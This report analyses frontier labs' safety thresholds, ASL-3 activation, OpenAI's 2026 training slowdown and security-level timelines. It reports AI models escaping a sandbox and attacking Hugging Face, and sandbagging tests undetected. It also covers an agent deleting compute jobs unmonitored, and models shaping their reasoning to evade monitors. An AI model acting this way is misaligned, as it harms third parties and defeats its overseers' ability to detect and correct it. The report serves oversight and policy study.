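Anthropic treats the threshold as a possible early warning. It is most worried about an effective scaleup of between 1,000 and 10 billion times within a year. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings a 9-fold scaleup, so this scenario would fit roughly three to ten years of progress into one. Meeting the threshold requires only two years of progress in one.

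### OpenAI: Astra is below High

OpenAI published its finding on 3 September in GPT-6 Astra's system card, a report on the model's abilities and safeguards. The company used five tests of self-improvement. It had dropped two older tests because models were close to the maximum score on one and some problems in the other were unsolvable.

One of the five uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. OpenAI regards debugging as a possible early sign of research ability, because it often means searching through a lot of information but doesn't require building new infrastructure. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41. It did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but fell below the score OpenAI takes to indicate High. With so few bugs, solving two more would have raised the score by almost five points.

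In the other tests, Astra wrote low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware, sped up the training of a small language model, improved existing models within five hours, and competed in data-science contests. It did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at training the small model. OpenAI cautions that this doesn't show that Astra can design and operate a full-scale training run.

None of the five tests measures how much Astra speeds up OpenAI's own researchers. But OpenAI defines its High threshold by that speedup, which it compares to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could fail a fifth of the debugging problems and still speed researchers up that much if it saved them enough time on everything else.

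The results are also a lower bound, as OpenAI acknowledges, because better tools or more time might bring out more ability. A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model was able to underperform on tests without being caught. This makes a low score weaker evidence of low ability than it used to be, though it doesn't show that Astra held back on the research tests.

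The September finding applies to GPT-6 Astra. It doesn't settle the status of GPT-6.2 Astra, a later model.

### Google DeepMind: neither level reached

The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both the acceleration level and the automation level as "CCL not reached", according to the forecasting service FutureSearch. FutureSearch considers Google DeepMind well short of even the alert thresholds that precede those levels. In October, it estimated a roughly 31% chance that the company would report a crossing before the end of 2027.

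Outsiders can't check the label for the acceleration level without Google's internal records. The label also applies only to Argon, not to later Gemini 4 models.

### OpenAI's research intern

Three days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". By this it means a system that works on clearly specified research problems while people direct it, and that can finish some jobs a skilled researcher would need a few days for. In autumn 2025, it had set itself a deadline of September 2026 for building one. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

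According to OpenAI's figures, its median researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest-using tenth were each using more than $7,000. So many researchers now take technical problems to agents that one team has stopped holding office hours for troubleshooting.

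The announcement is consistent with the finding that Astra is below High, at least on OpenAI's terms. This is because an intern needs more direction than a mid-career engineer, and OpenAI's staff still often had to step in. FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that the announcement met a stricter version of the milestone, which required an "autonomous" system.

But the line between the two is blurry. A researcher in 2024 who had several assistants, each able to finish some multi-day tasks, might well have considered them together as valuable as one good engineer. OpenAI could reasonably answer that an engineer also notices when the task itself is a mistake. Its data somewhat support that answer, since high-level planning is still a minimal share of what the agents write.

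### Why more agent work doesn't settle it

OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. This figure measures how long agents run, so an agent that spends eight hours on a failed approach counts as much as one that finds a useful improvement in the same time.

Even successful agents speed up only part of the job. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, half spent coding and running experiments and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If agents make the first half four times as fast, the project takes 6.25 weeks, so research runs at 1.6 times its old speed. If they did the first half instantly, the project would still take five weeks, so research would only double in speed. Even that assumes enough computing power for all the extra experiments.

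This is why AI can bring very large gains on individual tasks but only modest gains overall. Tom's Hardware reports that when Anthropic asked each new model to make some training code run faster, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Three months later, Anthropic still believed its research hadn't doubled in speed.

OpenAI also expects that the overall pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its usage figures, because the work that is hardest to automate will become the bottleneck. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so agents alone can't explain the record.

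### A sevenfold acceleration in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is a more direct measure of progress. It measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on the company's own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated from this record that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as companies add computing power and data, would suggest a slowdown.

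A sevenfold faster fall in loss may not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold, even though one test for that threshold is progress at only five times the 2024 pace for several months. The test concerns whole generations of models, which companies also improve through reinforcement learning after pretraining. The speed-up in models' capabilities could therefore be much smaller than sevenfold, or possibly larger. METR's baseline also covers four years, whereas OpenAI's is 2024 alone.

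Faster progress wouldn't cross OpenAI's Critical threshold if it came mainly from more computing power, better data or people's ideas, because the threshold is about a model that can improve AI by itself. However fast the loss is falling, OpenAI's staff still set the priorities, so AI isn't yet doing all of the research.

Anthropic's threshold is easier to meet on causation, because automation only has to plausibly account for a substantial part of a doubling in the rate of progress. If capabilities at Anthropic were improving even a third as fast, relative to the old trend, as OpenAI's loss is, they would be improving at more than twice the earlier rate. The remaining question would be how much AI had contributed, which is also disputed. METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's current acceleration to AI assistance, while Anthropic didn't think AI had caused its largest recent jump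 in capability.

The loss figures are still the strongest public sign that something has changed, because they measure results rather than the amount of work done. They make OpenAI's September finding look somewhat dated. They are weaker evidence that a model has replaced researchers, which OpenAI's Critical threshold and the other two companies' automation routes require.

### Which obligations apply now

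| Company | Determination | What applies because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Threshold met, based on expected progress | Its planned safeguards fall due; commitments to delay could apply |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra below High in self-improvement | Nothing under this category |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Argon below both research levels | No safety case or higher security under the research levels |

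Anthropic planned to complete its security projects, logging, alignment assessments and red-teaming by the time its models reached the threshold. If Mythos 5.2 hasn't reached it, Anthropic can argue that the deadline hasn't passed, even though the company has declared the threshold met.

Anthropic has finished some of this work. Besides the red-teaming goal, it reported in October that it had built a prototype to check that nobody has tampered with its models' output, and was using the prototype on all internal traffic. The same month, it added goals for the physical security of its data centres.

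Logging was much less complete in the summer. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a monitor that checked 25% of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model used tools. In one incident, an agent deleted many computing jobs on a sensitive cluster. Monitoring covered neither the agent nor the employee who had started it, so Anthropic learned of the problem from the missing jobs.

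The weights had only ASL-3 protection, and nothing in the November determination requires Anthropic to raise it.

The duty to delay when clearly ahead could in principle apply now, but given OpenAI's figures, it is hard to argue that no competitor is close. The postponed training run and the 14-day wait are therefore still voluntary. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last.

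Because Astra is rated High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, OpenAI already has to apply the security controls that a High rating in self-improvement would require. The cybersecurity finding also led to the alignment tests before internal use. The self-improvement category wouldn't require those tests for a model that helped with research but was poor at hacking.

Google DeepMind staff can use Gemini 4 Argon to automate research without the safety case that the research levels would require. They would need that safety case only if the company decided that Argon or a successor had reached one of those levels.

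## What did Anthropic's ASL-3 activation show about release timing?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the safeguards it had designed for models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. This was the first time a leading AI company raised its safeguards because of a capability threshold. There is no public evidence that the safeguards delayed the release. Anthropic had been building them for at least seven months, but it had also narrowed its security requirement eight days before the release.

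### Why Anthropic couldn't rule out the threshold

The threshold concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would reach it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) compared that help with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

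Anthropic worried most about biological weapons that could start a pandemic. It expected an amateur to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it aimed to prevent a model from helping throughout the project rather than to keep every individual fact secret.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Specialists at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%. People who could also use the model without its safeguards averaged 63%, or 2.53 times as much.

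Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times and significantly higher at 5 times or more. Opus 4 was therefore just within the acceptable range. At 2.8 times, the group with Claude would have averaged 70%, and Anthropic reported the group's actual score as 63%, plus or minus 13 points.

Other evidence was mixed. On one of two long virology tasks, Opus 4 scored above the level that Anthropic takes as a sign that a model has reached the threshold. Its score on the other fell in a range that calls for more testing. But everyone in the planning trial made critical errors.

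Anthropic called the activation precautionary because it hadn't determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. Its policy still required the safeguards, because Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below. Anthropic therefore had to act once it could not rule out the danger, which usually happens well before anyone can prove that the danger exists. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, showed an uplift of 1.70 times in the trial and kept the older ASL-2 safeguards.

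### How long Anthropic had been preparing

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic describes ASL-3 in its first policy |
| October 2024 | It publishes its plans for ASL-3 and reports that it is building the safeguards |
| Early 2025 | It publishes research on the classifiers that will screen requests |
| After the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 | It decides to protect its next most advanced model under ASL-3, whatever the tests show |
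| 14 May 2025 | It narrows the security standard |
| 22 May 2025 | It releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 |

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two reasons for deciding early. The company wanted the safeguards ready before it might need them, and it expected to have to improve them through use.

Anthropic made the decision about three months before the release, but it had begun preparing earlier. In October 2024, it wrote that many of the planned security measures were already in place. It had discussed one of them, requiring a second person to approve access to model weights, as early as July 2023. Anthropic hasn't published start dates for the classifier or security work, but the work began at least seven months before the release. The release came twenty months after the first policy.

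The classifiers are separate language models that screen requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information. At launch they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also searched past conversations for misuse, paid outsiders to report jailbreaks, and exempted some vetted customers with a legitimate need from the classifiers.

The largest tests of this approach used earlier classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and each needed at least an estimated 33 hours. The classifiers Anthropic released were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. Anthropic also tested the released classifiers, but its most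 detailed figures came from the challenge.

Security was also good enough to start with but unfinished. Anthropic had added more than 100 controls, including a system that limits how fast data can leave the computers holding the weights. The weights are so large that stealing them under this limit would take a long time, and Anthropic could notice. But the system was "preliminary", and Anthropic expected to reach very restrictive limits only over time. Anthropic also still had to remove exceptions to its controls and ways around them. Its standard anticipated that 5–10% of employees would work on security, and 5.2% did.

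Anthropic was still adjusting the biology classifiers in 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes retraining one of them to interfere with fewer harmless questions. In the months before May 2025, Anthropic had enough time to build a first version it judged sufficient, and it could make corrections after release.

### No sign of a delay

Earlier in May, while Anthropic was still finalising the safeguards, its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME, "We really don't want to impact customers" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). Neither that article nor Anthropic's own accounts of the activation mention a postponement. Anthropic hasn't published its original planned release date, so it could have delayed the release by a few days or weeks without outsiders noticing, but a long delay is unlikely.

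Anthropic argued that its policy gave it a commercial reason to finish the safeguards on time, because it would lose customers if it couldn't release new models. On this account, the threat of a delay led the company to build the safeguards, and an actual delay would have meant that its planning had failed.

The safeguards don't seem to have slowed Anthropic's research much either. Anthropic required extra review of some changes to sensitive code, but used Claude to help review routine ones. It said this didn't significantly slow its engineers. In February 2026, Anthropic said it had achieved ASL-3 alone and at "reasonable costs". GovAI notes that Anthropic kept the protections against chemical and biological weapons when it rewrote its policy that month.

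The activation gave outsiders almost no time to respond. The public learned of it on the day of the release. Anthropic's policy required the company to notify the US government when a model needed more than ASL-2, but set no deadline for doing so.

### The security change eight days earlier

ASL-3 security previously had to protect against all insiders except "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic widened this exception to all "sophisticated insiders", which it defined as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access, regardless of skill. ASL-3 still had to protect against other employees.

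Anthropic called this a minor revision. It reasoned that the biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights anyway. For a model able to replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic thought the main danger was that the model might sabotage the company's work, which has little to do with theft.

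The argument about biology is reasonable, but critics thought the change was larger than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic didn't disclose how many employees had this kind of access, and they could make up a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account. If Anthropic's security can't stop an employee with access to the weights, it may not stop a hacker who has that employee's password.

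Critics also suspected that Anthropic had lowered the standard because it was about to miss it. The timing supports this suspicion, but Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard, or it may have concluded while preparing for the release that the old wording required more than Anthropic intended. It hasn't published enough about its security in early May to settle the question.

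Some critics doubted that Anthropic met even the new standard. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that ASL-3 must still stop corporate espionage teams, including any at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which also run data centres for others. The standard excludes sophisticated insiders, but this exclusion seems unlikely to cover a cloud provider's staff who can reach the weights, because the policy applies it to Anthropic's "internal employees".

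On 31 March, less than eight weeks before it released Opus 4, Anthropic had also dropped its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Lovely (2025) objected in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* that Anthropic released the model without the tests it had promised, which were meant to warn that a model was nearing ASL-4. Anthropic told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that it had since defined the capability thresholds for ASL-4. It had written in its March change log that keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity.

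Both changes made it easier to release Opus 4 on time. Anthropic could adjust the standard as the deadline approached, which weakens the case as evidence that a company can meet a fixed standard by its deadline.

### What would have happened if the safeguards weren't ready?

Anthropic's policy at the time didn't automatically require a delay. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures, as long as these gave the same level of assurance as ASL-3 and were quicker or simpler to install. They had to share the plan with the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The alternatives depended on what was missing:

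| Missing safeguard | Interim measures | If those weren't enough | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against misuse | Block some answers, hand certain topics to a weaker model, or make monitoring more sensitive | Withdraw the model and offer one below the threshold | None |
| Security for the weights | Keep the weights on an isolated network that meets ASL-3 | Delete the weights | Pause any new model once it is equally capable |

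"Equally capable" meant that the new model had at least as much effective computing power. If a model was just below the threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could also limit how much larger the next model could be until ASL-3 was ready.

Unfinished classifiers could therefore have delayed the release of Opus 4, but not the training of its successor. Anthropic's researchers could probably also have kept using Opus 4, because the policy relied on access controls and monitoring for internal use. Only a security failure could have directly slowed the development loop, and Anthropic narrowed ASL-3's security requirements on 14 May.

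Even then, Anthropic expected interim measures to be available and thought it would rarely need to delete weights or withdraw a model. It had promised to choose whichever sufficiently safe measure changed its customers' experience least. So the policy was unlikely to cause a long delay at ASL-3, even if Anthropic had prepared badly.

### Does this carry over to research automation?

Early preparation should help with any threshold. Version 2.2's early signal for automated research was a model that could do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place, or nearly so, by the time a model reached that point. But the release of Opus 4 was easier to prepare for than a research automation threshold, for several reasons.

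Most of the people Anthropic worried might use Opus 4 to make biological weapons couldn't access it until it was released, so the release was a natural deadline for the classifiers. But research automation begins with a company's own staff, so safeguards that start on release day could be months late. Weights can also be stolen before release. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4 during training, so weights that might have needed ASL-3 security existed before the company announced that this security was in place.

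Classifiers don't transfer well to AI research either. Anthropic could block a small set of biological questions and leave the model almost as useful to everyone else. A company can't block AI research, because its staff want the model for that work. It can monitor the work or restrict what the model may do, but strong restrictions would lose some of the speed that makes the model valuable. Companies would therefore have more reason to weaken these safeguards than Anthropic had to weaken its biology classifiers.

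ASL-4 also sets a higher security bar than ASL-3, which did not require protection against governments that specifically target Anthropic. According to Perrigo, the company considered itself vulnerable to such attackers when it released Opus 4, and aimed to be able to stop them by the time it needed ASL-4. A model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required ASL-4. Anthropic later warned that costs might not stay reasonable at higher levels.

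The exclusion of insiders would also matter more if AI agents did much of a company's research, because some of them would probably need access to the systems that process weights. ASL-3 no longer had to stop human insiders with that access. In 2025, Anthropic said a separate affirmative case would deal with sabotage by models, but it dropped the requirement for that case in February 2026.

Anthropic's engineers also knew roughly what they were building, because the company had described ASL-3 twenty months before needing it, which it never fully did for ASL-4.

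Faster AI progress would also shorten the time available. Anthropic had about three months between launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it saw that the next model might need ASL-3, and releasing Opus 4. If progress were twice as fast, a comparable step would take about six weeks.

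## What did OpenAI's slowdown of August 2026 show?

In August 2026, OpenAI held back some of its training while it improved security, partly because its new model Astra had come close to a capability threshold. The threshold concerned hacking rather than automated AI research, but the slowdown is the closest any company has come to testing a trigger that affects training. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described it as possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model because of cyber concerns. Some training stopped, but much of it continued, and the longest-lasting effects were on how OpenAI ran its models rather than whether it ran them.

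### From the first finding to the release

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during internal tests and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Astra was not involved.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI suspended any work with Astra that didn't meet its new security rules.

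On 18 August, OpenAI published a fuller account, which mentioned a two-week pause in reinforcement learning. On 1 September, it confirmed that Astra was Critical but declined to say when it would release the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). It released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first finding. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work.

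Outsiders therefore had almost four weeks' notice of what Astra might be able to do, whereas Anthropic gave no such notice before it released Claude Opus 4.

### What stopped and what continued

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Running its most advanced models on research computers with code or internet tools | A restricted version returned "fairly quickly", the rest case by case | Incident |
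| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Incident |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Probably both |
| Astra work that didn't meet the new security rules | From 7 August until each project complied | Threshold |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Unclear |

OpenAI didn't say when the hold on the largest run began. If it began when the two-week pause did, it lasted three and a half to five and a half weeks. The real delay may have been shorter, because OpenAI still called the run "planned" on 18 August and it may not have been due to start until later.

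The runs that OpenAI held back longest were for future versions of Astra, so the slowdown delayed part of the work on the next model as well as on Astra.

OpenAI continued much of its other work, including smaller-scale training and testing, and Astra projects that already met the security rules could carry on. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, adds that other research and work on customer products also continued. OpenAI's announcements mention no pause in pretraining. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some things down, "but neither is stopping".

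The development loop as a whole doesn't seem to have slowed much, since OpenAI ran a record number of experiments per researcher in the same month. A few very large runs may matter more than thousands of small ones, but the count would probably have fallen if the slowdown had seriously restricted researchers.

### What it cost

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and on 26 August it referred to "significant cost and delays" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Neither statement gave a figure, nor did its announcements of 1 and 3 September. Experts told Fortune that the computing power OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, but that estimate doesn't cover the pause.

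OpenAI said that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. This percentage varies a lot between kinds of work.

The system first runs simple detectors on the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check its actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work.

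The 20% overhead applies only to monitored inference, not to all of OpenAI's computing power, so Constantin overstates it by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If 60% of the computing power in a training run goes to inference that needs monitoring, monitoring adds 12% (20% of 60%) to the computing power the run needs. On the same chips, a ten-week run would then take about eight days longer.

Unlike the pause, this cost recurs with every run. It is also easier to offset, since OpenAI could buy more chips or make the monitors more efficient. But buying more chips can't satisfy a rule that stops a run until staff have checked something.

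The slowdown also took staff time. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said OpenAI had moved 25% of its production engineers to securing the company. He also said safety, security and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development". If he is right, this work now partly determines how fast OpenAI builds models, though he was speaking as the company's president just before a major launch.

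### Did the threshold or the incident cause the slowdown?

OpenAI's explanations differ slightly. On 18 August, it cited both the incident and the Astra finding and told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the incident to make its training systems more secure.

The dates support the September explanation. If the two-week pause was over by 18 August, as OpenAI's wording implies, it began by about 4 August. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the evening of 6 August, too late to have started the pause, although early test results might have contributed.

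The threshold had a clearer effect on how OpenAI's staff could use Astra. For any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, OpenAI's general rule is to monitor reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools. On 7 August, it extended monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, including everyday coding for staff. OpenAI says it also encrypted Astra's weights and required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use.

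The incident and the threshold probably both caused the hold on the largest run. The hold followed directly from the pause after the incident, but the run was for a future version of Astra, and OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra because of the threshold.

According to Axios, every major AI company had recently reported cyber incidents. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. So not every company that had an incident paused, although OpenAI's incident may have been worse.

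When a model breaks into another company, there is a victim, headlines and pressure to act. Doubling the speed of research might not involve anything that looks like an accident, so OpenAI would have to stop training because a threshold had been crossed, without that pressure. The two-week pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would stop in that case.

OpenAI's remedy, which let work resume in isolated environments, was also unusually well suited to preventing hacking, because a model that can't reach the internet can't easily attack anyone. Isolation does much less to reduce the danger that AI progress becomes too fast to oversee.

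OpenAI was also slow to notice the problem that led to the pause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs, including an alert on 27 June. One internal team had seen a model gain forbidden internet access in late May, more than seven weeks before OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July. That delay was about twice as long as the time between the Astra finding and the release.

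Part of the reason was that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Underestimating a model also makes thresholds less reliable, because the company is less likely to test the model thoroughly or declare that it has crossed one.

### Did OpenAI follow its halt clause?

The dispute over the models that had attacked Hugging Face began two weeks before the Astra finding. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, Nolan (2026) asked several specialists whether those models were already Critical. If they were, the halt clause should have applied in July.

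Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, thought the unreleased model very much appeared to meet the definition of Critical. He asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards in place before continuing. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading of the definition suggested Critical, since the models had operated independently over a weekend. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

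Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. One route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the break-in had involved the most severe kind. The other requires attacks on "hardened" targets, so OpenAI could dispute how well defended Hugging Face was.

OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. When OpenAI summarised that report on 26 August, it called the main model "highly capable" but gave no rating for it. On 1 September, it said Astra was the first model it was designating as Critical.

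The experts' reading is more natural for the unreleased model, which attacked a real company for days without anyone directing it. But the definition is loose enough that OpenAI didn't clearly break its own rule. OpenAI also quarantined the model's weights, which probably restricted that model more than a formal Critical rating restricted Astra.

For Astra itself, the answer depends on what "halt further development" means:

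| Reading of the clause | Did OpenAI comply? |
|---|---|
| All development of the model must stop | No, because some Astra training continued |
| Each project must stop until it has adequate safeguards | Largely yes, judging by OpenAI's account |
| Development must stop until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Arguably, since it listed new controls on the day it announced the finding |

OpenAI acted on the middle reading. It told Axios (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026) that it would slow development of Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. Slowing down is a sensible way to handle a dangerous model, because some of the suspended work was safety research, which OpenAI moved to secure environments first. But it falls short of the halt that the framework promises.

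OpenAI hadn't yet written the "Critical standard" that the clause refers to, so it had to decide what the standard required while its largest training run was on hold, and then judge for itself whether it had met the standard. It restarted that run four days before confirming that Astra was Critical. To its credit, OpenAI didn't wait for certainty before adding safeguards. But the most important part of the slowdown was already over by the time it formally designated Astra as Critical.

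The specialists had a stronger complaint about safeguards against misalignment, which a model rated High in cybersecurity needs for large-scale internal deployment. In February, the Midas Project and others had claimed that OpenAI skipped these safeguards for GPT‑5.3‑Codex. OpenAI replied that a model needed them only if it could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT‑5.3‑Codex had not shown it could.

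That defence is much harder to make for models that operated for days in July. Johnson asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitors didn't run on the evaluations involved, and that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could still argue that a test isn't a large-scale deployment, but then the rule didn't cover the setting in which the models did the most damage.

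### How OpenAI used the time

OpenAI used the slowdown mainly to improve security. It separated research projects from each other and from the internet, removed shared services that a model might exploit, and had Astra search the company's systems for flaws. These improvements should outlast the slowdown, and they protect against misbehaving models as well as thieves.

Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on most alignment tests. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from inside OpenAI, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and Sol 73 times. In another test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking problems and planted a forbidden target nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attacked the target in 55% of trials at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never attacked it.

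It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the slowdown. OpenAI describes Astra's alignment as the result of several long-running projects, some of which changed its pretraining, so much of the work must have been done before August.

Outside testing was less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 trials when the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often suspected that the tasks were simulated, so it might behave better or worse in real ones.

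The testers also had little time. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models, had three days. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found weren't substantial evidence either way, partly because Astra often recognised it was in a test. The UK institute couldn't finish its tests of how easily Astra could evade monitoring while working as an agent. A slightly longer delay could have helped with both problems, and OpenAI had already shown it could wait.

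The most worrying finding was that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, and Astra writes less of it and has more control over what it writes. In one test, OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%.

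Astra can also do more than Sol without writing anything down. The UK institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition maths problems that take people about 31 minutes. For Sol, the figure was under four minutes.

When OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test and hide it, a monitor that read only their reasoning caught Astra less than 11% of the time but Sol almost every time. Monitors that also saw the models' actions did much better on some tasks and caught every attack on the planted target. They were much worse at detecting deliberately poor test results, since a bad answer looks much the same whether or not it is deliberate.

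OpenAI released Astra anyway, arguing that it was better aligned than Sol and that monitoring was only an additional layer of protection. This is reasonable if the alignment results are reliable, but they are less reliable when a model recognises tests, which is also when a company most needs to read the model's reasoning. OpenAI thinks that if later models decline as much as Astra did, it would probably soon be far less confident in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

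The finding didn't lead to a longer delay, and nothing in OpenAI's framework specifically required one. OpenAI now promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that its models are aligned. It hasn't said what the limit is, so outsiders can't tell whether another drop like Astra's would hold back the next model.

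## How long do the required safeguards take to build?

In August 2026, OpenAI restarted its largest training run after a few weeks of work on isolation and monitoring. The security that Anthropic and Google DeepMind recommend for fully automated research would take much longer. Limited public evidence suggests that a company needs months to reach SL3, probably more than a year to get from SL3 to SL4, and several years to reach SL5. Stopping until it reached SL4 would amount to a pause, which none of the three companies' policies clearly requires.

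### Estimates for each level

| Level | Time | Money | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Months, judging by ASL-3 | "Reasonable costs" for ASL-3, according to Anthropic | Small for ASL-3, according to Anthropic |
| SL4 | Probably more than a year from SL3 | Unclear | Significantly greater than at lower levels, according to RAND |
| SL5 | About two to five years | Tens of billions of dollars for data centres | Probably large |

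The figure for SL3 is based on Anthropic's experience with ASL-3, which took at least seven months to prepare. ASL-3 is a somewhat easier target because, unlike SL3, it doesn't require protection against sophisticated insiders.

SL4 is the hardest to estimate because most public figures are for SL5. The best clue is Anthropic's plan to improve its security beyond ASL-3. In May 2026, Anthropic was aiming to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by 1 July 2027, about fourteen months later. It doesn't claim that these improvements would meet SL4.

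Estimates for SL5 vary more. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Nevo, the first author of RAND's report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that the United States is years away from being able to protect its AI systems against hostile states, and proposes a government-led effort lasting two to three years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development.

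The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, wants leading AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It wrote the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* with help from security staff at AI companies, including Anthropic's deputy head of security and OpenAI's head of security. The first draft, from March 2026, covers only the measures a company must plan years ahead. It lists a company that is close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case for SL5.

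According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that it might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone, citing RAND's statement that such security is "currently not possible". But RAND was describing SL5, and Anthropic recommends security near SL4 for automated research. SL4 is difficult to achieve, but it doesn't require completely isolating the weights, as SL5 does.

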